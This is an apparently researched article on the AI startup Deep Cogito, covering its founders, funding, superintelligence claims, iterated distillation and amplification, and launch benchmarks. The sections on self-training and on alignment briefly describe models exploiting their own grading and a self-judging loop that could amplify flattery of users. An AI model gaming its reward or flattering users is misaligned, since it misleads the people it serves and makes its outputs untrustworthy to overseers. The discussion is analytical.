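# Drishan Arora and the founding of Deep Cogito

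## The founders, their roles and the company's funding

Deep Cogito is a San Francisco company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two former Google employees, Drishan Arora and Dhruv Malhotra, founded it in 2024. The company worked out of public view until 8 April 2025, when it released five models for anyone to download and announced that it was building "general superintelligence". It uses this term for AI that would match people across tasks and also find abilities nobody has yet imagined.

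Deep Cogito builds its models from base models that other companies have published. A base model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next stretch of text. What it learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers; a "70B" model has 70 billion of them. A base model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards to make it follow instructions, reason through problems or specialise. Training the base model usually costs far more than post-training, and some of the companies that pay for it, including Meta with its Llama models and Alibaba with Qwen, publish the resulting weights. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), Deep Cogito's launch post, described the company's first models as "starting from pretrained Llama / Qwen base checkpoints", a checkpoint being a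 saved copy of a model.

Distillation is a common form of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger model or of a process that uses more computation. Developers typically give a large model a collection of prompts, save its answers and train a smaller model on them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito releases open-source language models that outperform Llama* (2025). Deep Cogito's method, iterated distillation and amplification, instead uses extra computation to improve a model's answers, then trains that same model on them.

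The Cogito models are also hybrid reasoning models. A user can get an answer immediately or have the model write out its working (a reasoning chain) first. Writing out the working takes longer but tends to produce a better answer.

Deep Cogito calls its models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact, because people who download the trained weights can run or modify the models but do not necessarily get what they would need to rebuild them. For one later Cogito model, the European Open Source AI Index found the weights online but found no sources for the post-training data and no training code in the code repository.

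### An application for a different company

The details below about Deep Cogito's first months rely on an account by Aditya Agarwal of South Park Commons, a San Francisco fund and founders' community that invested in the company early. He published it as *Why We Backed Deep Cogito* (Agarwal, 2026) on 26 August 2026, the day the company announced a new funding round in which his firm took part. Agarwal was close to the events, but he also had an interest in how they look two years later.

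In March 2024 Arora and Malhotra joined the Founder Fellowship, South Park Commons' programme for people starting companies. Their application described a search company. Once they were in, Arora told him that the search company was not the plan. Arora wanted to start from base models that other companies had published and bring Llama 3 up to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model, through "much better alignment". Alignment here means roughly the same as post-training, which brings a model's behaviour closer to what its users want.

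About three months later, by Agarwal's account, Meta released Llama 3.1 and Google, the founders' old employer, released Gemma 2. The releases left Arora with no reason to improve Llama 3 and, Agarwal writes, "made his entire approach obsolete". They also supported his bet that smaller models could come much closer to large ones than the field assumed. Arora retrained on the newer base models, kept to his schedule and got strong test results, though Agarwal gives no figures.

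Any company that builds on other people's base models risks having months of post-training lose their value when a better base model is released. But the new model is also a better starting point, and a company whose main asset is its training method can apply that method to it. Arora seems to have seen it that way.

The next obstacle was money. Agarwal recalls an industry consensus that a leading model took billions of dollars, which made it awkward for a team of a few people to pitch the company. His answer is that Deep Cogito was "forking" Llama. Forking a software project means copying its open code and developing the copy in a new direction, and companies have grown out of forked databases and operating systems. He insists that the word is technically accurate as well as good salesmanship, because the company continued to pre-train the base model before doing any alignment work.

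VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* described the launch models more modestly as "fine-tuned" from Llama, meaning adjusted by a comparatively light round of further training. Deep Cogito's launch post said the company had used a fraction of the computing power usual for "post/continued training". It did not distinguish post-training from continued training, so it leaves unclear which description is more accurate.

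SiliconANGLE, crediting the technology site TechCrunch, reported that Deep Cogito was founded in June 2024. Arora's career profile lists him as chief executive from the same month. The company is a Delaware corporation and may also have been incorporated that month, but the reports mention only its founding.

### The founders at Google and at Deep Cogito

Arora's career is the better documented of the two founders', though most of the information comes from Arora himself. According to a copy of his career profile, Stackforce's *Drishan Arora*, he earned a degree in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, and a master's in computer science at Columbia University, then joined Google in September 2016. He spent the following years getting the search engine to answer questions directly, including work on the short extracts shown above Google's results, the "people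 also ask" box, and techniques for detecting false or misleading content. An older biography, COE-IoT's *Drishan Arora*, describes him as a tech lead for question answering in Google Search and Google Assistant, and as visiting faculty at Plaksha University in India, where he taught "Artificial Intelligence at Scale".

In his last year at Google, according to his profile, Arora led the language-model work for the company's generative search, first called Search Generative Experience and later AI Overviews, which writes a summary answer above the list of links. The work spanned the Search, DeepMind and Gemini teams. This would be directly relevant experience, since it meant adapting large models for a product with a huge audience. Press coverage picked up the claim, though VentureBeat attributed it to Arora in April 2025, calling him a former senior software engineer "who says he led" that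 work. A few months later, VentureBeat described him as "previously a lead LLM engineer at Google". His profile gives his job title as senior software engineer, so the later phrase is better read as a description of what he did.

According to the profile, Arora left Google in May 2024. If both dates are right, he began the fellowship about two months before leaving.

Malhotra's record is much thinner. *Deep Cogito*, a page about the founders from their first backer, South Park Commons, lists Malhotra as a product manager at DeepMind and Google Search, and as a tech lead at Google Search and Microsoft Office. A product manager decides what a product should do and for whom, while a tech lead directs the engineers who build it. The entry also mentions an ambition to "turn tech research into viable businesses" and an interest in robotics, education, energy and space. Arora's entry on the same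 page says that he is working on "RL alignment techniques for LLMs + information retrieval" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Information retrieval means search, so the phrase covers both the company described in the application and the plan behind it.

Arora is chief executive and the one who explains the models to the press and on X. Not much has been published about Malhotra's day-to-day work at Deep Cogito. There is little public evidence that Arora runs the research and Malhotra runs the product, as their earlier careers might suggest.

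The firmest evidence of the founders' formal positions is Form D, a notice that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. It names a company's executive officers and directors. Deep Cogito filed one on 8 April 2026 and an amended version on 24 April. The copies published as Innolope's *Deep Cogito Inc. raised $28.5M* and *Deep Cogito Inc. raised $40.0M* list Arora as an executive officer and director, and Malhotra only as a director. An executive officer, roughly, heads a principal part of the business or makes its policy, while a director sits on the board that oversees management and may not work at the company. The filings therefore don't show whether Malhotra had a full-time job at Deep Cogito or any job there beyond the board seat.

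SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) calls the co-founder Dhruv Malrana, but the April filings and South Park Commons give the surname as Malhotra.

### The seed round and its disputed date

When Deep Cogito launched in April 2025, South Park Commons was the only investor named in news coverage. SiliconANGLE, relying on TechCrunch, reported that the founders had raised an undisclosed amount from the firm. The company's launch post said it was "well-funded by some of the best VCs in AI" but did not name the venture capitalists. The plural suggests that South Park Commons was not the only one.

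VentureBeat gave a fuller account of the company's funding when it covered Deep Cogito's second family of models, released on 31 July 2025. It reported a $13 million seed round that had closed in November 2024, five months before the company's launch. A seed round is typically a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to professional investors. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round, taking the main part in setting the terms. Eric Vishria, a partner at Benchmark, joined Deep Cogito's board.

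Funding databases give other dates. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Deep Cogito raising $13M in July 2025* lists 1 July 2025 and adds three individual investors, Spencer Kimball, Gokul Rajaram and Amjad Masad. The entry in raising.fi's *Deep Cogito* is dated 3 August 2025. Preqin's *Deep Cogito* lists July 2025 and a different amount, $10.5 million.

Most of this disagreement probably arises because the sources date different events. A round closes when the investors sign the documents and pay for their shares. The company announces it when it decides that publicity would be useful, which can be many months later for a start-up still working in secret, and some rounds are never announced. Databases that rely on public announcements tend to record the later date. StartupIntros states that its date is that of the announcement.

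November 2024 is the best-supported date for the seed round's closing. Deep Cogito thanked Vishria, "who led our seed round", in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the post that accompanied its release of 31 July. The past tense means that the round cannot have begun on 3 August. The April boast about venture capitalists suggests that the round closed before the launch, which would also rule out July.

Deep Cogito's spending is also consistent with it having had $13 million since autumn 2024, though this is weaker evidence. By the end of July 2025 the company had trained eight models at a stated combined cost of under $3.5 million, including data generation and more than a thousand training experiments. It could comfortably have paid for that from $13 million. But nobody has published the size of South Park Commons' first investment, so it is impossible to say how far the founders could have got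 without Benchmark.

Only VentureBeat reported the month, and it did not give a source. A closing in January 2025, for example, would fit the rest of the evidence just as well, but one in July or August would not.

The amount is much more likely to be $13 million than $10.5 million. VentureBeat and two of the databases give the higher figure, and it matches the total reported after the next round.

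### The Series A

Deep Cogito announced its next round, a $43 million Series A, on 26 August 2026. A Series A usually follows the seed round and tends to be larger. TQ Ventures led the round, and SiliconANGLE listed the other participants as Benchmark, Nexus Venture Partners, Atreides Management, South Park Commons and Zscaler, a publicly traded cybersecurity company. Zscaler was a customer before it invested, according to Agarwal, and uses Deep Cogito's service for training custom models on a business's own data.

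Deep Cogito seems to have had nearly all of its Series A money four months before it announced the round. In a Form D dated 8 April 2026, it reported raising $28,524,961 of a $39,999,956 offering, and sixteen days later it reported the full amount in an amended form. Companies must file within fifteen days of the first sale, so if Deep Cogito filed on time, it sold the first of these shares no earlier than 24 March. The forms do not identify the offering as a Series A, but its size is about right, and the directors listed include Schuster Tanger of TQ Ventures. The company announced a total of $43 million, about $3 million more than the amount on the amended form, and no published document explains the difference.

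The filings also show that the board had four members in April 2026. Two were the founders, and the other two, Vishria from Benchmark and Tanger from TQ Ventures, came from the lead investors in the two rounds.

SiliconANGLE put the company's total outside funding at more than $56 million, in line with its $13 million seed round and $43 million Series A. Two other start-ups it named as working on self-improving AI raised far more that spring. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May, and Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April.

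## What "general superintelligence" means and the argument for reaching it

Deep Cogito defined general superintelligence in one sentence near the end of its launch post. The company wanted to match human abilities and also "uncover entirely new capabilities we have yet to imagine". Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has nearly the same sentence.

General superintelligence would not be limited to one task, unlike AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players but could only play Go. The new capabilities would also take it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The company treats AGI as the lesser goal, writing that better reasoning alone may bring AGI closer but that general superintelligence needs more.

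In April 2025, VentureBeat described the company's goal as "AI smarter than all humans in all domains", which is more than Deep Cogito's own sentence requires. A system that matched people at most things and also found, for example, a new kind of mathematical proof would arguably fit the company's wording, even if the best surgeons and novelists were still better at their own work.

The sentence also doesn't give anyone a way to tell whether the company has succeeded. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that beats large groups of experts on virtually every task. The report's example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Nobody could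 run that as a test, but it specifies which people the system has to beat, how many of them there are and how long they get.

Deep Cogito specifies none of this. "Human-level" could mean an average adult or the leading specialist in each field, and nobody can design a test for a capability that nobody has imagined. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so on a loose reading of Deep Cogito's sentence, the same system could count as both AGI and general superintelligence.

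### The argument from game-playing programs

The launch post also explained why the company thought the goal was within reach. An overseer, in this argument, is the person or stronger model whose examples or judgements supply the training signal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs such as AlphaGo became superhuman by combining reasoning that improves with more computation and self-improvement that an overseer's ability does not strictly limit.
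2. Current language models have a ceiling. Small models inherit the limits of the larger models they learn from, and the largest models learn mostly from data that people have curated.
3. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) removes the ceiling, because the model learns from improved versions of its own answers.
4. More computation can therefore carry language models past human level.

By July 2025 Deep Cogito was more confident, writing that building superintelligence is "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem". Its plan was to develop a training recipe that can improve a model's intelligence without limit, then put more computing power into the recipe until the model is better than people. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step, because anyone who had such a recipe would mostly need money after that. Calling the problem tractable therefore assumes that such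 a recipe exists.

The company's account of the game-playing programs is sound. Before choosing a move, such a program searches through many possible continuations and ends up visiting the promising moves most often. Developers then retrain its neural network to favour those moves, so that the next search starts from better guesses. This describes AlphaGo Zero better than its predecessor AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games. The company argued that the reasoning a language model writes before answering is a looser kind of search, but that the retraining step was missing. That step would turn the results of the search into what the company calls "intuition".

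The claim about ceilings is only partly right. A model that learns by copying has no obvious reason to do better than what it copies. But by 2025 developers were also using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems many times and earns a reward whenever its answer matches a known solution or its code passes a test. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique for the strong results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models. The technique requires checking answers, which is often much easier than finding them.

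Language models have since far surpassed their overseers in some fields. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. They also mention hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. So human ability is not an inherent limit where a machine can check the work.

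The ceiling is more plausible for creative writing or for long tasks with several acceptable outcomes. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that automatic scores for such work are still only proxies for what people want, and that people cannot inspect everything a model produces.

### How IDA works

Each round of IDA starts with amplification, which uses extra computation to improve the model's answers. In a footnote to its launch post, Deep Cogito gave three examples: the model can write out a chain of thought before it answers, check an answer it has already produced, or produce several answers to the same prompt.

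Distillation then trains the model to give the better answers directly, and the cycle repeats. The improved model should also be better at reasoning and checking, so the next amplification starts with a stronger model.

Deep Cogito says it kept the reasoning chains of its first models fairly short, partly because short chains are easier to distil. In July it wrote that copying final answers without the reasoning behind them "is not useful", but it did not describe what it does instead. It also gave its largest model at that point a training signal on the reasoning itself, to discourage wandering.

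The basic loop of IDA is older than Deep Cogito. OpenAI researchers published a version in 2018, and the launch post cites two earlier works for it, though SiliconANGLE called IDA "internally developed" in August 2026. Deep Cogito's own contribution is its particular way of amplifying and distilling, most of which is private.

### A toy example

A simple calculation illustrates why the loop could work and how it could go wrong, though it is not Deep Cogito's method. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. Amplification means asking the model five times and taking the majority answer. Assume that the five attempts err independently and that distillation is perfect, meaning the retrained model is as accurate in one attempt as the vote was.

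If p is the chance that a single attempt is right, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

For p = 0.6, this comes to about 68%. The retrained model starts at 68%, and another vote of five raises that to about 81%. A third round would raise it to 95%, without anyone giving the model the right answer in any round.

If the model starts at 40% instead, the same procedure gives about 32%, then 19%, then 5%. Its answers agree with each other more often as they get worse, so judged only by that agreement, the two cases look identical.

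More votes don't help with this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows if each attempt is right more than half the time, and approaches zero if each is right less than half the time. If a model is right 60% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, its average score stays at 50% through every round of voting while its confidence rises.

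When a real question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more. But attempts by one model tend to share the same misconceptions, and if all five attempts make the same mistake, voting won't correct it.

### What tells the model that an answer is better

Go does not have this problem because the rules decide who won, whatever the program believed about its position, and that result corrects the search. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests work similarly. But no rule settles whether one letter of condolence is better than another, or whether a summary has left out the important part.

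Deep Cogito says it uses IDA in all domains, including those where answers cannot be verified automatically. It has not published the signal it uses to identify the better answers in those domains, and the strength of the AlphaGo analogy depends heavily on that signal.

SiliconANGLE reported that Deep Cogito also uses reinforcement learning, in which a second neural network gives feedback on the model's responses, and that the company grades individual reasoning steps as well as final answers. If the second network learned its standards from people or from a stronger model, then the system still has an overseer. The July post also listed human data among the company's training costs, so people were still involved, though the company did not explain what they contributed.

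### Experiments on self-training

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has to supply its own training signal. They had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answer each mathematics problem 32 times, and rewarded every answer that agreed with the most common one, whether or not it was correct. They then tested the model on competition problems outside the training set.

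It worked surprisingly well at first. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as the original. On two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the best result from training with the correct answers. On the largest, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved.

But on DAPO the model peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The collapsed model agreed with itself perfectly because it produced near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. That would work, but it brings back an outside check.

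He and colleagues tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They trained a smaller Qwen model on DAPO with five kinds of self-generated reward, some based on agreement between answers and some on the model's confidence, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

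They also worked out why. Let p be the share of the model's answers that go to its current favourite. Rewarding agreement pushes that share towards

kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is a number greater than 1 that depends on how far the training lets the model move from its previous behaviour. The favourite's share therefore keeps growing, and whether the favourite is correct appears nowhere in the formula. If the favourite stays the same throughout, the model ends up giving it every time. A proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

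In a separate test, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in its existing answer.

Some of their results are more encouraging for a company like Deep Cogito. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse. In one run, the model improved on other tests even though its majority answer was wrong on nearly all 32 training problems. He and colleagues suspect that so little data changes the model only locally and leaves its general reasoning intact.

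They also had models check their own work on an arithmetic puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The checking became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit its own grading, but then recovered. The model did get better at the puzzle, with one version improving from just above 60% to over 80%. Deep Cogito gives answer checking as an example of amplification, so this is probably the closest published support for its approach, though checking an answer to this puzzle is far easier than finding one.

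The choice of base model matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models, the two families that Deep Cogito started from, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. With self-generated rewards, the Qwen models improved in mathematics and science, which their original training had covered well, but the Llama models did not improve. A 3-billion-parameter Llama succeeded only after the researchers trained it on written-out reasoning, and it did best when they had trained it on more mathematical text before that.

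These experiments weaken the argument that more computation will take models past human level. The launch post attributed future gains to computing power and to how well the loop works. The second matters more, because extra computation made the models worse when the signal was poor. The experiments don't refute IDA, since their models were small, their rewards were crude, and Deep Cogito may well combine several signals, including outside checks where they exist.

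Deep Cogito reported that its early experiments showed systematic improvement that carried over to most tasks. It did not publish how many rounds it had run or how much each one improved the models, which is the evidence most relevant to its claim. Its launch benchmarks compared the models only with other open models, so they could not show whether the loop can take models beyond human ability.

### Whether IDA is an alignment strategy

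Deep Cogito introduced IDA as a "scalable and efficient alignment strategy". If alignment just means post-training, as it did in Arora's early plan for the company, the label isn't misleading. In AI safety, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and the 2018 version of the method was an attempt at this.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. One example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, and copies of the model answer them. The person then combines the answers, deciding how much weight to give cost against convenience. The model is trained to produce the final result on its own, and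 the person can then use copies of the improved model to answer harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues noted that their method closely resembled AlphaZero, a later program in the AlphaGo line, except that it had no external objective. No rulebook defines a good transit system, for example. The objective exists only in how the person divides up the question and weighs the answers, so the person "must be involved". They hoped the model would learn human values along with the ability to do the task.

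A person doesn't have to be involved in every question. In the 2018 design, a second model learns to imitate a person's decisions and generates most of the training data, but the decisions still come from a human originally. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm made the decisions instead of a person, and the problems were five artificial ones, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The results showed that the training loop could learn such tasks, but Christiano and colleagues said they gave no evidence on whether people can break down messy real-world questions.

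Deep Cogito's three examples of amplification are writing out reasoning, checking an answer and producing several answers, all of which a model can do without a human. If no human is involved, the loop's standard for what counts as better must come from an outside test or the model's existing preferences. The toy example applies to values as much as to facts. If a model is slightly inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and it also judges which of its own answers are best, more rounds could make it better at flattering them.

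The company has not shown enough to justify calling IDA an "alignment strategy". In April 2025 it listed IDA's advantages as better performance, speed and freedom from the overseer's limits. These all concern what a model can do, and a method can provide all three without making the model more faithful to what people want. Yang and colleagues are broadly hopeful about training with less human supervision, but they still call human intent essential and warn that a system's independence from supervision does not measure its alignment.

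Safety researchers have wanted more protection than a human in the loop provides. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) pairs amplification with a separate safeguard, in which the human and the current model together inspect the new model as it changes during training.

Deep Cogito recognised this problem in its July post, where it wrote that every part of its process has to work for systems smarter than people, and that this calls for "techniques that can reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". This is compatible with the April argument, since a company can stop relying on overseers as the source of a model's ability and still need them to catch its mistakes. But the company did not describe those techniques in the July post.

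## The April 2025 launch and how the press reported it

Deep Cogito released its first five models, all hybrid reasoning models, on 8 April 2025 under the name Cogito v1 Preview. They had 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Deep Cogito wrote that a small team had developed them in about 75 days. It called them early checkpoints and promised updated versions of all five, plus larger models of 109, 400 and 671 billion parameters, in the coming "weeks / months". The larger models followed on 31 July. According to a list that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted that day, the 70B was the only one of the original five sizes in the July release.

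People could download the April models from Hugging Face or through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They could also pay Fireworks AI or Together AI to run the models for them. Ollama had counted about 24,600 downloads by mid-April.

### Base models and licences

Deep Cogito put the base model's family in each model's name. In its Hugging Face list, the 3B, 8B and 70B are Llama models, and the 14B and 32B are Qwen models.

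The licence depended on whether a model belonged to the Llama or Qwen family. The smallest model, the 3B, came under Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, according to its Hugging Face page, Deep Cogito's *cogito-v1-preview-llama-3B*. Deep Cogito lists the Llama 3.1 licence for the 8B, and the hosting company Featherless lists the same licence for the 70B in *cogito-v1-preview-llama-70B* (2025). The Qwen models came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users, according to Deep Cogito's *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B* and Featherless' *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-32B* (2025).

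Deep Cogito called all five models open source, but they were released under two different sets of terms. Three came with the Llama licence. According to VentureBeat, it allows commercial use up to 700 million monthly users, after which a business needs a paid licence from Meta. Very few businesses are that big, but open-source licences conventionally don't exclude anyone based on how many users they have.

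### How the company tested the models

Deep Cogito compared each model with others of about the same size. In direct mode, the rivals were the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had made from their own Llama and Qwen base models. In reasoning mode, they were Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and the "distilled" versions of R1, a very large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The distilled versions are much smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Several reporters later confused them with R1.

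The published results came from these benchmarks:

- MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, mostly from practice exams and teaching materials. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options.
- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. (It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.)
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday scene.
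- GSM8K has arithmetic word problems at school level, and MGSM has some of the same problems in other languages.
- MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions.
- LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Its organisers add new questions every month, drawn from recent papers and news articles among other things, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, as LLM Stats' *LiveBench* describes.
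- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures tool calling, meaning whether a model can write a correctly formatted request to other software, such as a weather service.

Deep Cogito said it had removed the test questions from all its training data by string matching, which finds identical text. That would miss reworded or translated questions. It also couldn't undo the effect of any test questions that the Llama and Qwen base models had already learned from the web, where such questions circulate widely. The second problem matters less here because rivals with the same base models had the same advantage.

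### The results

VentureBeat published the fullest set of the company's figures, and these are some of the best and worst of them:

| Cogito model and mode | Benchmark | Cogito | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct | MMLU | 65.4% | 58.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| 3B, direct | HellaSwag | 81.1% | 62.3% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| 8B, direct | MMLU | 80.5% | 67.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| 70B, direct | MMLU | 91.7% | 85.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
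| 8B, reasoning | MATH | 60.2% | 80.6% (R1 distillation, 8B) |
| 70B, reasoning | MATH | 83.3% | 89.0% (R1 distillation, 70B) |

The 14B and 32B models had smaller leads of around two or three points over their Qwen2.5 counterparts on combined scores. In its launch post, the company claimed that its models beat the best open models of each size on "most" standard benchmarks, which fits these figures. On its Hugging Face pages, it left out "most" and said that the models beat their counterparts in both modes, which the MATH results contradict.

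Those results also weaken the company's case against distillation. Deep Cogito had cited its 70B model's wins over Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, both of which it described as distilled from larger Meta models, as evidence that IDA was more scalable. But the R1 models were distilled too, and at 8 billion parameters they beat Cogito by 20 points in mathematics. This suggests that, for mathematics at these sizes, learning from a strong teacher worked better than Deep Cogito's training. Some of the 20-point gap may have been a deliberate trade-off, since the company kept its reasoning chains short and long ones help a lot in mathematics. The results also don't refute the argument that small models inherit their teachers' limits, because a small model can be far below its teacher.

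Cogito 70B narrowly beat Llama 4 Scout, which Meta had released only days earlier, by 54.5% to 53.3% on what VentureBeat called aggregate scores, probably the LiveBench average. Scout is larger overall, with 109 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 17 billion of them at a time. Cogito 70B uses all of its parameters, so it does roughly four times as much computation per word.

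On MMLU, the 70B model did slightly worse when it reasoned first (91.0%) than when it answered directly (91.7%). If IDA works as intended, training should move the benefits of reasoning into the direct answers, so the two scores should converge. They would also converge if the test had become too easy for reasoning to make a difference, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

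The largest margins were in tool calling. Cogito 8B scored above 89% on every type of call, while Llama 3.1 8B scored between 35% and 54%. In a footnote, Deep Cogito admitted that most of this improvement came from Meta's failure to post-train Llama properly for the task, rather than from better capabilities alone. The company wrote that the difference is "significantly less" when a user describes the required format in the prompt.

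### A test from outside the company

Two researchers in Munich tested the 8B and 70B models for a study of energy use, *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, published in June 2025. They gave 14 models the same 500 MMLU questions, 100 each from philosophy, world history, international law, abstract algebra and school mathematics. Each model answered the questions once as four-option multiple choice and once in its own words. OpenAI's o4-mini model graded the free answers against the official ones.

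Cogito 70B in reasoning mode came first with 84.9% across both formats, six points ahead of the 70B version of R1. Its multiple-choice score was 91.0%, the same as the company's figure for MMLU. The multiple-choice format favoured reasoning models, though, because the researchers limited other models to a one-word answer.

The free answers are a fairer comparison, and the scores on them were much closer. Cogito 70B scored 78.8% with reasoning and 76.4% without, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 75.0%. Without reasoning, Cogito led Qwen by seven questions out of 500. That lead is too small to establish which model is better, but the score puts Cogito 70B among the strongest open models of its size on this kind of question.

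The study partly supports what Deep Cogito said about short reasoning. Across both formats, the 70B model's emissions were about a third lower than the R1 version's, and the researchers attributed emissions mainly to the amount of text a model produces. However, the 8B model produced the longest answer in the study, using 37,575 tokens (words or parts of words) to answer a single algebra question.

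### Why the scores reveal little about superintelligence

The launch results are reasonable evidence about post-training. Cogito 3B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B assistant started from the same base model, so the differences between them must come from what each company did afterwards. But Deep Cogito didn't publish results for a model trained on the same data without the IDA loop, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from IDA and how much from other causes, such as better training examples.

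The same scores are barely relevant to superintelligence. People already know the answer to every question in MMLU and MATH, so a model can do no better than match the answer key. The 70B model scored 91.7% on MMLU, so even a far more capable system could beat it by only about eight points.

High scores can also overstate ordinary reasoning ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) describes a cycle in which models outgrow each benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one. Deveci and Ataman attribute this partly to real progress and partly to test questions that probably ended up in the training data, and ask whether beating a benchmark demonstrates reasoning at all. Deep Cogito made a milder concession, writing that benchmark scores "only loosely correlate" with how well a model serves its users.

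### What the news reports led with

VentureBeat led with the company's emergence from stealth and devoted most of its article to the benchmarks. It made clear that the company had supplied the results, and it was the outlet most willing to report the bad ones, including both MATH comparisons that its models lost.

SiliconANGLE was more careful about attribution. It stated without attribution in its headline that the models outperform Llama, but in the article it wrote that the company "claims" this and described the comparison as an internal test. SiliconANGLE reported that, according to the company, the 70B model had beaten Llama 3.3 on all seven benchmarks in that test.

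TechCrunch covered the launch too, and three other outlets credit it by name. SiliconANGLE relies on it for its facts about the founders and their backer. ETCentric's *Deep Cogito Is Out of Stealth with Hybrid Reasoning Models* (2025) credits TechCrunch for its explanation of hybrid reasoning. EMARKETER's *Hybrid AI challenger Deep Cogito takes aim at OpenAI and Meta* cites TechCrunch for the company's claim to beat rivals in "both speed and accuracy". The text of Deep Cogito's launch post has no figures for how fast the models answer.

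The launch post also doesn't mention the founders' names, the founding date or South Park Commons. Digital Watch's *New AI firm Deep Cogito launches versatile open models* and AIM Research's *From Stealth To Superintelligence, Meet Deep Cogito* include all three without citing a source. The most likely source is TechCrunch, directly or through another outlet, though the company could have told reporters itself. Agreement among reports on these facts therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

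Descriptions of Malhotra's former job at DeepMind changed as the story spread. SiliconANGLE and Digital Watch called him a product manager, but ETCentric and AIM Research called him a researcher. South Park Commons lists no research post for him.

None of the fuller reports quotes a named outside expert or describes a reporter running the models. TechRound mentions praise from "early testers" without identifying any.

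### Errors in the coverage

The company's own pages had the correct information for much of what reporters got wrong. VentureBeat wrote that the models were fine-tuned from Llama 3.2, which is correct only for the 3B model. It also applied Meta's licence terms to all five models, so a business that relied on the article would have wrongly believed that the 14B and 32B models had a user limit. VentureBeat repeated the mistake about the base models in July, in *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*.

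Some press reports confused DeepSeek R1 with its distilled versions, which made Deep Cogito's models look much stronger than they were. EMARKETER and AIM Research both reported that the models beat R1, but Deep Cogito had compared them only with the distilled versions. VentureBeat named the distilled model correctly at first, but then called it "DeepSeek R1" when describing the 70B model's MATH result.

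ETCentric traced IDA to OpenAI in 2016, two years before the OpenAI paper on the method. It also described the distillation step as transferring a larger model's abilities to a smaller one, but SiliconANGLE correctly explained that IDA trains the same model that produced the answers.

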